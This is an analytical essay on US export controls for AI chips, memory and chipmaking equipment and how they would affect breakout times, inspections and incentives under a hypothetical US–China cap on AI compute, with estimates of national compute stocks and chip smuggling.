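# United States export controls under a joint US–China cap on AI compute

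## United States chip controls and the idea of a joint compute cap

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the hardware used to build modern artificial intelligence. The restrictions cover AI chips, which are the processors that train and run AI systems, the fast memory used with them, and the machines that make both. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the rules. The Netherlands and Japan apply matching rules to their own makers of chipmaking equipment.

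Under a joint compute cap, which is a separate idea from export controls, the United States and China would agree on an upper limit on AI compute and check each other's compliance. "Compute" means the computing capacity used to train or run AI systems, measured either in chips or in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer. No such agreement exists, and there is no public sign that the two governments are negotiating one, including in the AI dialogue they announced in 2026.

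Suppose the United States and China agreed to the same cap on AI compute while US export controls stayed in place. American laboratories could order hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's newest chips, and Chinese laboratories could not. This difference may matter little while both sides comply, because neither may train anything above the limit. It would matter much more if one side broke the agreement, since the side with more and better chips would finish the forbidden system sooner. American officials could regard that advantage as insurance, while Chinese officials could see it as a reason not to sign, or could ask Washington to lift the controls as a condition of signing. Whether the controls and a cap can coexist depends on how much the difference matters to each side, which depends on what the controls actually stop.

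### The layers of control

The best-known layer of the controls covers finished chips. BIS restricts chips mainly by speed, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the chips that Chinese companies most want, so refusing to license those sales blocks the quickest way for a Chinese company to add compute. It does not affect chips already in China or chips that China makes itself.

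China's home production of AI chips depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed next to the processor to supply its data. A processor works only as fast as data reaches it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* records that BIS gave HBM its own entry on the control list in December 2024. The restriction also covers some memory made abroad with American technology. A company like Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, may therefore have a working processor and a factory to make it but lack the memory to finish the product.

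Chipmaking equipment is the layer furthest back in the supply chain. In its press release *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for etching, deposition, lithography and inspection, and on three types of software. The bureau also claimed jurisdiction over some foreign-made tools that contain any American-made chip. The best-known restricted tool is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

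Chinese factories can partly work around the lack of EUV. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Barath Harithas describes how SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, reached the 7-nanometre generation in 2022 with older machines by exposing each layer of the chip several times to build up a pattern too fine for a single exposure. This method is slow and wasteful, and output has stayed small. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the production capacity of Chinese firms such as Huawei was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. Chinese output could still grow every year under this forecast if Nvidia's grew faster.

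All of these rules apply at the point of sale. Afterwards, someone has to find out where the chips went and who is using them, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls provide no way to do this. Smuggling is one result, and renting chips is another. Renting has driven the most recent changes in the law.

### How the rules have moved since 2022

Washington's earlier restrictions targeted particular Chinese firms. The October 2022 rules restricted the computing hardware itself, whoever the buyer was, a shift that *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats as decisive. They limited both what China could buy and what it could manufacture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, who sees these rules and their 2023 successor as the start of a "de facto non-proliferation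 regime" for the most advanced AI chips.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions that fell just under the new thresholds. In October 2023 BIS tightened the thresholds to cover them and also barred sales to the foreign branches of companies headquartered in China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. By then, Chinese buyers had received 790,000 of the two models, by Harithas's count. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 for the Chinese market. Engineers would probably respond the same way to any agreement that sets a numerical limit on hardware.

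The December 2024 package added the memory entry and most of the equipment list above. It also added 140 names to the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS said the package was meant to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses and to impair the growth of an independent Chinese chip industry. An agreement limiting the size of AI systems in both countries would directly serve the first aim but do nothing for the second. If Washington cared only about the first aim, it might trade away some controls for such an agreement.

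In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. In May 2025, days before the rule was to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, data centres multiplied in places like Singapore and Malaysia, where Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy.

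In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the Nvidia H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial, under which the agency refuses nearly every application, to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and the exporter must name remote users in China and several other countries.

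A month later, Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, assessed this change in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). They rank the H200 below Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation but cite an estimate that it is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip Chinese firms could legally buy. They also complain that Washington has never settled whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. The complaint seems fair, because the rules of 2024 and January 2026 are hard to explain by any single goal.

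### What is legal in December 2026

The latest change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and chiefly covers rented compute. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. BIS sets the threshold at a total of 12 million TPP across linked sites, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to about 750 H100s, a tiny fraction of the compute in the clusters on which companies train leading models.

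For a Chinese company the position in early December 2026 is roughly as follows:

- **Newest chips.** BIS presumes denial for anything faster than the H200 class, whether the buyer is in China or is a Chinese firm's subsidiary elsewhere.
- **H200-class chips.** A sale needs a licence, and BIS has granted some. By May 2026 it had approved about 880,000 chips, though Nvidia now says it has stopped shipping them, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).
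- **Rented chips abroad.** Small-scale use remains open. Above the threshold the data centre's supplier needs a licence, except where the chips run commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. Operators who already serve Chinese customers on that scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.
- **Rented chips in the United States.** Chinese companies may still build data centres on American soil and use them from abroad, as the analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, observe.
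- **Memory and equipment.** The licence requirements of 2022 to 2024 still form the base. High-bandwidth memory has a limited exception, and the new data-centre control leaves it out.

The November rule also requires licences for nearly all advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that too many of them are sent on to China. Firms headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), about 40 countries were already subject to such a requirement. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced processors made at foreign factories, which companies that can design chips but not manufacture them could use to get around the equipment controls.

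Lawyers dispute BIS's claim that large-scale renting to Chinese firms broke its rules all along because the October 2023 text forbade exports "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) finds that reading surprising, since the agency had never said so and the industry had relied on the opposite assumption. Drafters of any cap could face a similar problem, because a limit on "China's compute" means little until the parties settle whether it covers chips that Chinese firms own, chips on Chinese territory or chips that Chinese firms use.

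### How much compute each country has

The most widely circulated comparison is by Harithas, who projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million (a heading in his breakdown gives 4.8 million, but its entries add up to 4.6 million). However, he counted all chips equally, regardless of their computing power. About 1.9 million of China's chips were the H20 and its relative the B20. Each has a sixth of the computing power of an H200, so together they would equal little more than 300,000 H200s. Another 1.9 million of China's chips were Huawei's Ascend chips. He left out smuggled and rented chips.

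A fairer unit is the H100-equivalent, which weights each chip by its performance relative to one H100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By its count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total at the end of 2025. That is at least 10.7 million H100-equivalents, not counting other American owners, though some of those chips are in other countries.

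The evidence for China is thinner. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, drawing on Epoch's data, puts China's share at about 11%, but measures it in electrical power. Applying that share to the same 15 million gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's. So the American lead at the end of 2025 was at least six to one by this measure, about twice the lead implied by the raw chip count.

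Smuggling could change the Chinese figure a great deal. Nanos and his colleagues, who sell data on the chip supply chain, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Epoch AI's world total corresponds to a little over 10 gigawatts, so China's 11% share is about 1.1 gigawatts. If Epoch missed all of the smuggled chips, China would have more than double the compute Epoch counted. But nobody has published a reconciliation of the two estimates, and the smuggling estimate is a year more recent. All of these totals are also going out of date quickly, since Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025.

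### Three forms a cap could take

A cap on training runs would limit the total FLOP used to make any one model, for example to 10^26. Both countries already own enough chips to reach such a cap, so export controls have little effect on whether China complies. The controls mainly affect how far and how fast each country could exceed it. A developer might cheat by splitting one large run into pieces. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted about rented compute thought that if a job could run across about ten clusters, monitors would need a threshold ten times lower to catch it.

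A cap on total chips would limit each country's stock, and US export controls would determine whether China could ever reach its limit. If the limit were five million H100-equivalents for each country, the United States would have to retire more than half of its present stock. China would be allowed to triple its stock, but under the controls it could not legally buy most of the chips it would need.

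A cap on growth would limit how much compute each country adds in a year. An equal percentage limit would keep today's ratio and preserve the controls' past effect even after the controls ended. An equal number of chips would slowly narrow that ratio, but only if China's own factories or foreign sellers could supply the chips. The half-of-American-shipments condition in the H200 rule is a similar limit, but Washington set it alone and it binds only one side.

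### Breakout

The term "breakout", used for leaving a cap on compute, comes from nuclear arms control. A state's nuclear breakout time is how long it would need, once it decided to go ahead, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This depends on how many centrifuges the state has, how good they are and how much partly enriched uranium it holds. American officials defended the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran largely by arguing that it lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year, long enough for other governments to notice and respond.

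Under a compute cap, breakout means training a model above the agreed limit, secretly or openly, and breakout time runs from the decision until that model exists. Chips take the place of centrifuges. Part of the time goes on preparation: pulling chips off other work, wiring them together, finding the power. The rest is the training run, whose length follows from simple division:

training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved)

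An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak, and 40% of that is a reasonable assumption for a large run. If, for illustration, the cap is 10^26 FLOP and a forbidden model needs 10^27, training it would take about 290 days on 100,000 H100s, which Harithas gives as the size of the largest American cluster at the time of writing. On a million H100s it would take about 29 days. A million H100-equivalents would be about 9% of what the five big American companies owned at the end of 2025, and about 60% of everything in China on the estimate above. A government might take 9% of its companies' compute without much disruption, but taking 60% would halt most of the country's other AI work, and outsiders would be more likely to notice.

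Harithas draws a different conclusion from similar facts. He argues that China does not need to match America's chip total if it can gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory. That is right for a breakout to a model only modestly above the cap, where the American lead matters little. The lead matters more as the forbidden model gets larger. Harithas himself expects that by 2030 a single leading model will take millions of chips, more than China could assemble from smuggled, modified and domestically made ones.

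The nuclear comparison is weakest on what counts as success. The amount of uranium a bomb requires is roughly fixed, but nobody knows how much compute a decisive AI system would require, and that amount falls as researchers find more efficient methods. A breakout time calculated for one year's algorithms may therefore be too long for the next year's. The breakout time also has to be compared with the response window, the period in which the other side can detect the breakout and act before it becomes decisive. A 29-day run leaves very little of that window if inspectors count chips once a quarter.

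## How the controls lengthen the time China would need to break a cap

Export controls lengthen a breakout by limiting the number and speed of the chips that China can use. Written with symbols, the division that gives the length of a training run is:

breakout time = C / (N × r × u)

Here C is the run's FLOP, N the number of chips, r the peak speed of one chip and u the share of that peak that the run achieves. The controls reduce N because China can buy fewer chips, and they reduce r because the chips it can get are slower. Counting in H100-equivalents combines both effects in one number.

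### A worked example

Suppose the forbidden training run takes 10^27 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify a limit on training runs, and two of those set it at 10^27 FLOP. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

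The example uses the H100's 10^15 FLOP per second for r and assumes that u is 0.35, slightly lower than the 0.40 assumed earlier. Runs fall short of the peak partly because hardware keeps failing. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, as Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser note in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). A hidden site would probably do worse, because frequent visits by repair crews might attract attention.

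The size of China's stock is the least certain input. The example assumes 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI figure of 1.12 million for China, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 1.8 million inside the country, plus another million that Chinese companies rent abroad. The example leaves out the rented chips because their foreign owners could cut China off if it broke the agreement. It also assumes that in a secret breakout China declares 95% of its stock to inspectors and hides the other 5%.

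| Type of breakout | Chips used (H100-equivalents) | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, 5% of an assumed 1.5 million | 75,000 | 441 days |
| Secret, 5% of an assumed 3 million | 150,000 | 220 days |
| Open, all of an assumed 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 22 days |
| Open, all of an assumed 3 million | 3 million | 11 days |

These times leave out the preparations, which could take weeks or months.

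### Secret breakout

If the controls hold China's stock at 1.5 million when it would otherwise reach 3 million, they add about seven months to a secret run. Under quarterly inspections, the run would then have to go undetected through at least four visits instead of two. Such a doubling is plausible. The 880,000 H200-class chips that the US government has approved for sale, each roughly as fast as an H100 in training, would supply more than half of the extra 1.5 million if Nvidia shipped them all. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects such sales to add to China's supply rather than replace chips that China makes itself.

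The number of chips in a secret run is China's stock multiplied by the share it can hide, so inspectors who cut that share from 10% to 5% would gain as much time as controls that cut the stock in half. With a stock of 1.5 million chips, the secret run would take six years if China could hide only 1% of them and 110 days if it could hide 20%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's compute. These chips are the hardest to trace to an owner, so they could raise the hidden share well above 5%.

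The claim that controls add much time also depends on whether a country with more chips can hide more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, chiefly by satellite, if nobody tried to conceal them. With active concealment, they could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The example run would take nine years on 10,000 H100-equivalents and eleven months on 100,000. If no country could hide more than 100,000, a larger stock would help China very little, and the controls would add at most about 110 days, the difference between 441 days and 331.

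There are good reasons to doubt such a ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten's own rough upper limit for a hidden cluster is about a million chips, which is how many they think cannot be traced to an owner worldwide. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that advances in distributed training, in which separate data centres work on one model, could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips jointly carry out a large training run. Small sites are much harder to find than large ones, so the number of hidden chips might grow with the national stock. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret buildings. They add that export controls make this easier, because fewer governments then hold enough compute to need inspecting.

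Controls also affect how large a hidden site must be. The most advanced chips that smugglers sell in China, Nvidia's B200s, are each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 30,000 of them would supply the 75,000 H100-equivalents in the example. By ChinaTalk's conversion figures, the same site would need about 98,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, or about 223,000 of the older 910B. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* likewise puts the 910C at about a third of the B200's speed. More chips need more power, cooling and technicians, all of which inspectors can look for.

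However, a long breakout time helps only if somebody finds the breakout before it ends. Harithas, in the CSIS paper, suggests that China could disguise a large cluster as ordinary industry, for instance at an aluminium smelter, whose heavy electricity use would mask that of the chips. He expects that the United States may learn of major Chinese advances only one to two years after they happen. A 441-day run could finish within that time. The controls therefore need accompanying inspections, and most of the inspections in these proposals would require an agreement with China.

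### Open breakout

In an open breakout, a government announces that it is leaving the agreement, or stops admitting inspectors, and uses all its chips for training. The controls add very little time in this case, because doubling the stock of chips only cuts training from 22 days to 11, and the preparations would probably take longer than either. A single run on 1.5 million mixed chips would also be very difficult, since about half of the chips that ChinaTalk counts in China are Chinese designs from more than half a dozen manufacturers. A realistic open breakout would use fewer chips and take longer, but the other side would know about it from the start.

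The race that follows matters more in that case. If Washington could use all of the 10.7 million H100-equivalents that the five big American companies held at the end of 2025, it could finish the same run in about three days. In the 22 days China would need, the United States could train a model with seven times as much compute as China's. If China had 3 million H100-equivalents, that ratio would fall to about 3.6 to one.

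The ratio would also change during the race, depending on how quickly each side could add chips. Chinese output would keep falling behind Nvidia's even if Huawei did very well. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes that Huawei makes four million AI chips in 2027, five times as many as in 2025, and still puts its output at about 2% of Nvidia's. This gap would hardly matter in a race of a few weeks, but over two years it could matter more than the two sides' initial stocks. Part of the advantage would disappear if both governments had agreed to destroy any compute built after the deal once the deal collapsed, as one plan summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* proposes.

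### A response window that shrinks

The formula describes one training run on a fixed stock of chips. An agreement would last for years while both countries' stocks grew, and a country that broke out would do research as well as train a single model. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models this longer contest between a leader and a follower that agree to stop improving their most advanced AI systems but keep adding chips. The two don't represent particular countries, but one of the agreements Gan wants to test is a US–China pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

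The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the spread of methods from the leader's laboratories. Each month diffusion closes 10.6% of whatever gap remains, and at the start it supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops while the follower carries on, there is less and less left to copy, and the follower has to cover the last part of the gap with its own slow research. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. Gan derives a simple version of this result for a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed:

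catch-up time = ln(1 + k) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and k is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating in the second year therefore begins with the same capability as before but much more hardware, and it catches up sooner.

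The catch-up time is the leader's response window, and Gan uses it to calculate how much monitoring an agreement needs. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being answered gets 3.2, and one that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating no longer has a higher expected payoff than complying once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%. That chance is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the average number of findings per month during cheating and w is the window in months. A shorter window therefore requires a higher m to reach the same chance.

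Under Gan's assumptions, neither country will pay for inspections that would find a breakout in less than 18 months on average, because they would cost more than the country gains from the agreement. With that limit, inspections can have a 32% chance of detecting a breakout within the window only if the window is at least 6.89 months long, a length he calls the critical window.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Average time to a finding needed for deterrence (months) | Can the agreement hold? |
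|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months after 18.9 months of the pause. Until then, cooperation is what Gan calls "supportable", meaning both countries could rationally join and comply. The date depends heavily on his inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, the date comes forward to month 10.9.

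Gan describes all of this as an illustration. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, he chose the payoffs himself, and nobody has measured the rate of diffusion. His deterrence also provides little safety, which is more worrying for a government. If the follower cheated anyway at the start of the pause, it would succeed 68% of the time. The threat deters only a government that weighs the odds as he describes. He also assumes that a breakout is decisive once the follower overtakes the frozen leader. If the follower had to finish the whole course of development first, the breakout would fail in his example, because the leader would restart on schedule and still win.

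The window shrinks because the agreement Gan studies freezes capability but lets the number of chips grow. A cap on each country's total chips would stop the follower's research capacity from growing, so the catch-up time would not fall. A cap on growth would slow the fall. In Gan's supplementary tables, the last supportable date is month 18.9 if compute doubles every six months and month 10.9 if it doubles every three, so a limit on growth should make that date later.

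### How much time hardware limits add

Gan also calculates that a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could begin between two such countries at his baseline cost, but one could at half that cost, because the critical window would then be only 3.45 months.

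Gan's baseline is far from this case and probably far from China's situation too. The follower in that baseline does its own research at about 13% of the speed the leader would reach at the same capability, which corresponds to having 1.7% of the leader's compute. China's stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is about 14% of the American stock of 10.7 million. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so China would do its own research at about 37% of the American speed. Interpolating between the cases he reports gives a catch-up time of about eight months at the start of a pause. If China's stock doubled, the catch-up time would be about seven months, barely above the critical window. These estimates are rough because they compare national totals and assume that both countries devote the same share of their chips to research. They still suggest that controls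 could decide whether an agreement is possible, and that the 12-month window in his main example is optimistic.

Gan separately tests policies that would widen the leader's advantage, using the same 12-month baseline. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time, and cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Both cases represent hardware restrictions. Halving diffusion, by keeping research methods more secret, adds 2.9 months. In his example, protecting its laboratories' secrets would therefore help the United States more than restricting Chinese hardware.

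That ranking probably depends on his assumption that the follower makes 81% of its early progress by copying. In his simple formula, a 10% cut in the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months whenever the original lag is six months. A 10% cut in diffusion adds a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag, which is also 0.6 months if catching up takes 12 months but only about 0.2 if it takes eight. Hardware controls therefore become more valuable relative to secrecy as China relies more on its own research.

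Gan's model leaves out the costs and feasibility of these policies. In the model, the follower's payoffs stay the same however severely the leader restricts its hardware, so tighter controls never make it less willing to sign, and any restriction that lengthens the window can only help the agreement. This is a large omission because China might make the removal of the controls a condition of joining.

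Another of Gan's calculations shows how the omission could reverse the result. In his main example, each country expects half of the strategic control at stake if the agreement fails and they race. If the leader expects 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating, and the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to 10.8. At 60%, it moves to month 2.9. Export controls plausibly raise America's expected share as well as lengthening its window. Gan notes that these two effects would work in opposite directions, but his model does not connect them, so it cannot show which would be larger.

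### The same agreement seen from Washington and Beijing

Under the assumptions above, a secret Chinese run would take more than a year, while the United States could complete a run of the same size in days. The United States might therefore be able to respond in time even if it discovered the Chinese run late.

The controls do not lengthen America's breakout time. They may shorten it slightly, because chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China go to other customers, many of them American. If the United States also hid 5% of its stock, it would have about 535,000 H100-equivalents and could complete a secret run in 62 days, compared with 441 for China.

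Equal inspections would then protect the United States better than China. If inspectors in both countries needed six months on average to find a breakout, by Gan's formula they would have a 91% chance of finding the Chinese run before it finished but only a 29% chance of finding the American one. To give Beijing the same assurance as Washington, they would need to find American breakouts about seven times as fast, in roughly 25 days on average. Washington would have to accept far more intrusive inspections than it could demand in return, which Congress and the AI companies would probably resist.

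American officials can reasonably object that hiding 535,000 H100-equivalents would be much harder than hiding 75,000. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. An American run more than five times that size would involve several listed companies and thousands of employees, in a country whose press reports on data centres. If the United States could hide only as many chips as China, the two breakout times would be the same and equal inspections would provide equal security. Chinese officials might reply that the American government already runs large classified programmes, and that distributed training would let it spread the work across many ordinary-looking sites. As with China, the outcome depends on whether the number of hidden chips grows with the stock.

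Even with perfect inspections, China would have a weaker response to American cheating. Gan's agreement holds only if a country that discovers cheating would restart its own programme rather than wait. With his payoffs, restarting is worthwhile only for a country that expects to gain more than a third of the strategic control from the race. China, with about a seventh of America's compute, might well expect less. If so, its threat to restart would not be credible, and in the model no amount of monitoring would deter an American breakout. China could respond in ways that Gan leaves out, such as restricting exports of rare earths, but none of them would give it the computing power to catch up.

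## What lifting each kind of control would change, and whether it could be reversed

Lifting the controls would give China some of that computing power. How much and how soon would depend on which layer of controls was lifted. Finished chips could raise China's breakout capacity within months, memory within about a year, and chipmaking equipment only after several years. The layers also differ in how much Washington could take back if China then broke the cap.

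### Finished chips

An imported chip can be used for training as soon as a data centre has the power, cooling and network for it, and Chinese companies would buy a great many. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, weaker chips that US rules allow, at a combined list price above $35 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If they could spend the same money on B200s at $40,000 each, the top of the price range that Nvidia gave in 2024, they would get about 875,000 chips, or 2.2 million H100-equivalents. That would more than double China's assumed stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Under the same assumption that China hides 5% of its stock, a secret run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 180 days instead of 441. This is a high estimate of the effect of one round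 of buying, because Nvidia might not have that many chips to spare.

Washington could not recall chips already in China, and Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch. The company could stop supplying repairs and software updates, but smuggled chips already run in China without its support, so losing it would probably not stop a training run of a few months. The chips would wear out or become obsolete over several years, which is too slow to matter in a breakout.

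National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the November 2026 rule on remote access, a chip already installed in a foreign data centre can require a new authorisation if the centre begins to use it for large-scale Chinese customers. Washington could probably end Chinese companies' access to chips they rent abroad within days or weeks, because the data centre's owner is outside China and usually wants to keep buying American chips. Rented compute is therefore the easiest concession to withdraw, so Beijing would probably value it least.

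### The H200 as a trial

The closest thing to a test of lifting the chip controls began in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take a 25% cut. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the government collects this as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China. By May 2026 the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. None had received any chips, because the Chinese government was steering them towards domestic products.

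Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July, although Washington had licensed more buyers. That month Chinese officials told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report in The Information that CNA cites. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, and the officials wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference (running trained models).

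The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

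Nobody outside the companies knows how many H200s China has. In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while another said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. An H200 sells for roughly $30,000, so the quarter's $2.4 billion in revenue would cover about 80,000 chips, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the total may include other Hopper products. Nvidia may have booked some of the sales in other quarters, or the two sources may have counted chips that nobody has yet paid for.

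If 600,000 H200s crossed the border, China's assumed stock would rise from 1.5 million to 2.1 million, and the secret run would take 315 days instead of 441. If 80,000 crossed, it would take about 419 days. Either way, Beijing could admit the chips whenever it liked, without any further American decision. Morrison Foerster notes that American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Inspectors enforcing a cap would have to do the same, or they would leave out chips that could be trucked to the mainland in hours.

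The episode supports the claim that lifting chip controls would take effect within months. Eight months passed between Trump's announcement and the first deliveries, but politics in Washington and Beijing caused most of that delay, and the chips arrived quickly once Beijing allowed some imports. The episode also shows that an American licence does not by itself raise China's compute. It is a much weaker test of a bargain, since Washington asked for money instead of limits on AI, offered an older chip and attached conditions to every sale. Beijing's reluctance to import H200s is weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer of Blackwell chips or EUV machines.

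### Smuggled chips

China also has many unlicensed American chips, and estimates of their number vary widely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published one of the first careful estimates. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS researchers simulated two smuggling routes many times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random each time. In one route, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, order large numbers of servers and forward some of them to China.

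The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. The researchers call this data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate and several can advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimated the flow in two ways. For chips leaving the legal supply chain, it added up those reported in indictments and press investigations, then scaled the total up for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For chips arriving in China, it multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each might handle, which gave a median of 700,000.

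This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the second method reuses much of the CNAS model and both methods may draw on some of the same cases. About nine-tenths of the chips in the first method's list of allegations come from two cases, a prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro and reports of missing chips at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. The scaling assumes that about a quarter of all diversion is detected, a guess that Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

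| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Simulated smuggling routes |
| ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports it | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS figure projected forward |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Alleged diversions and Chinese resale |

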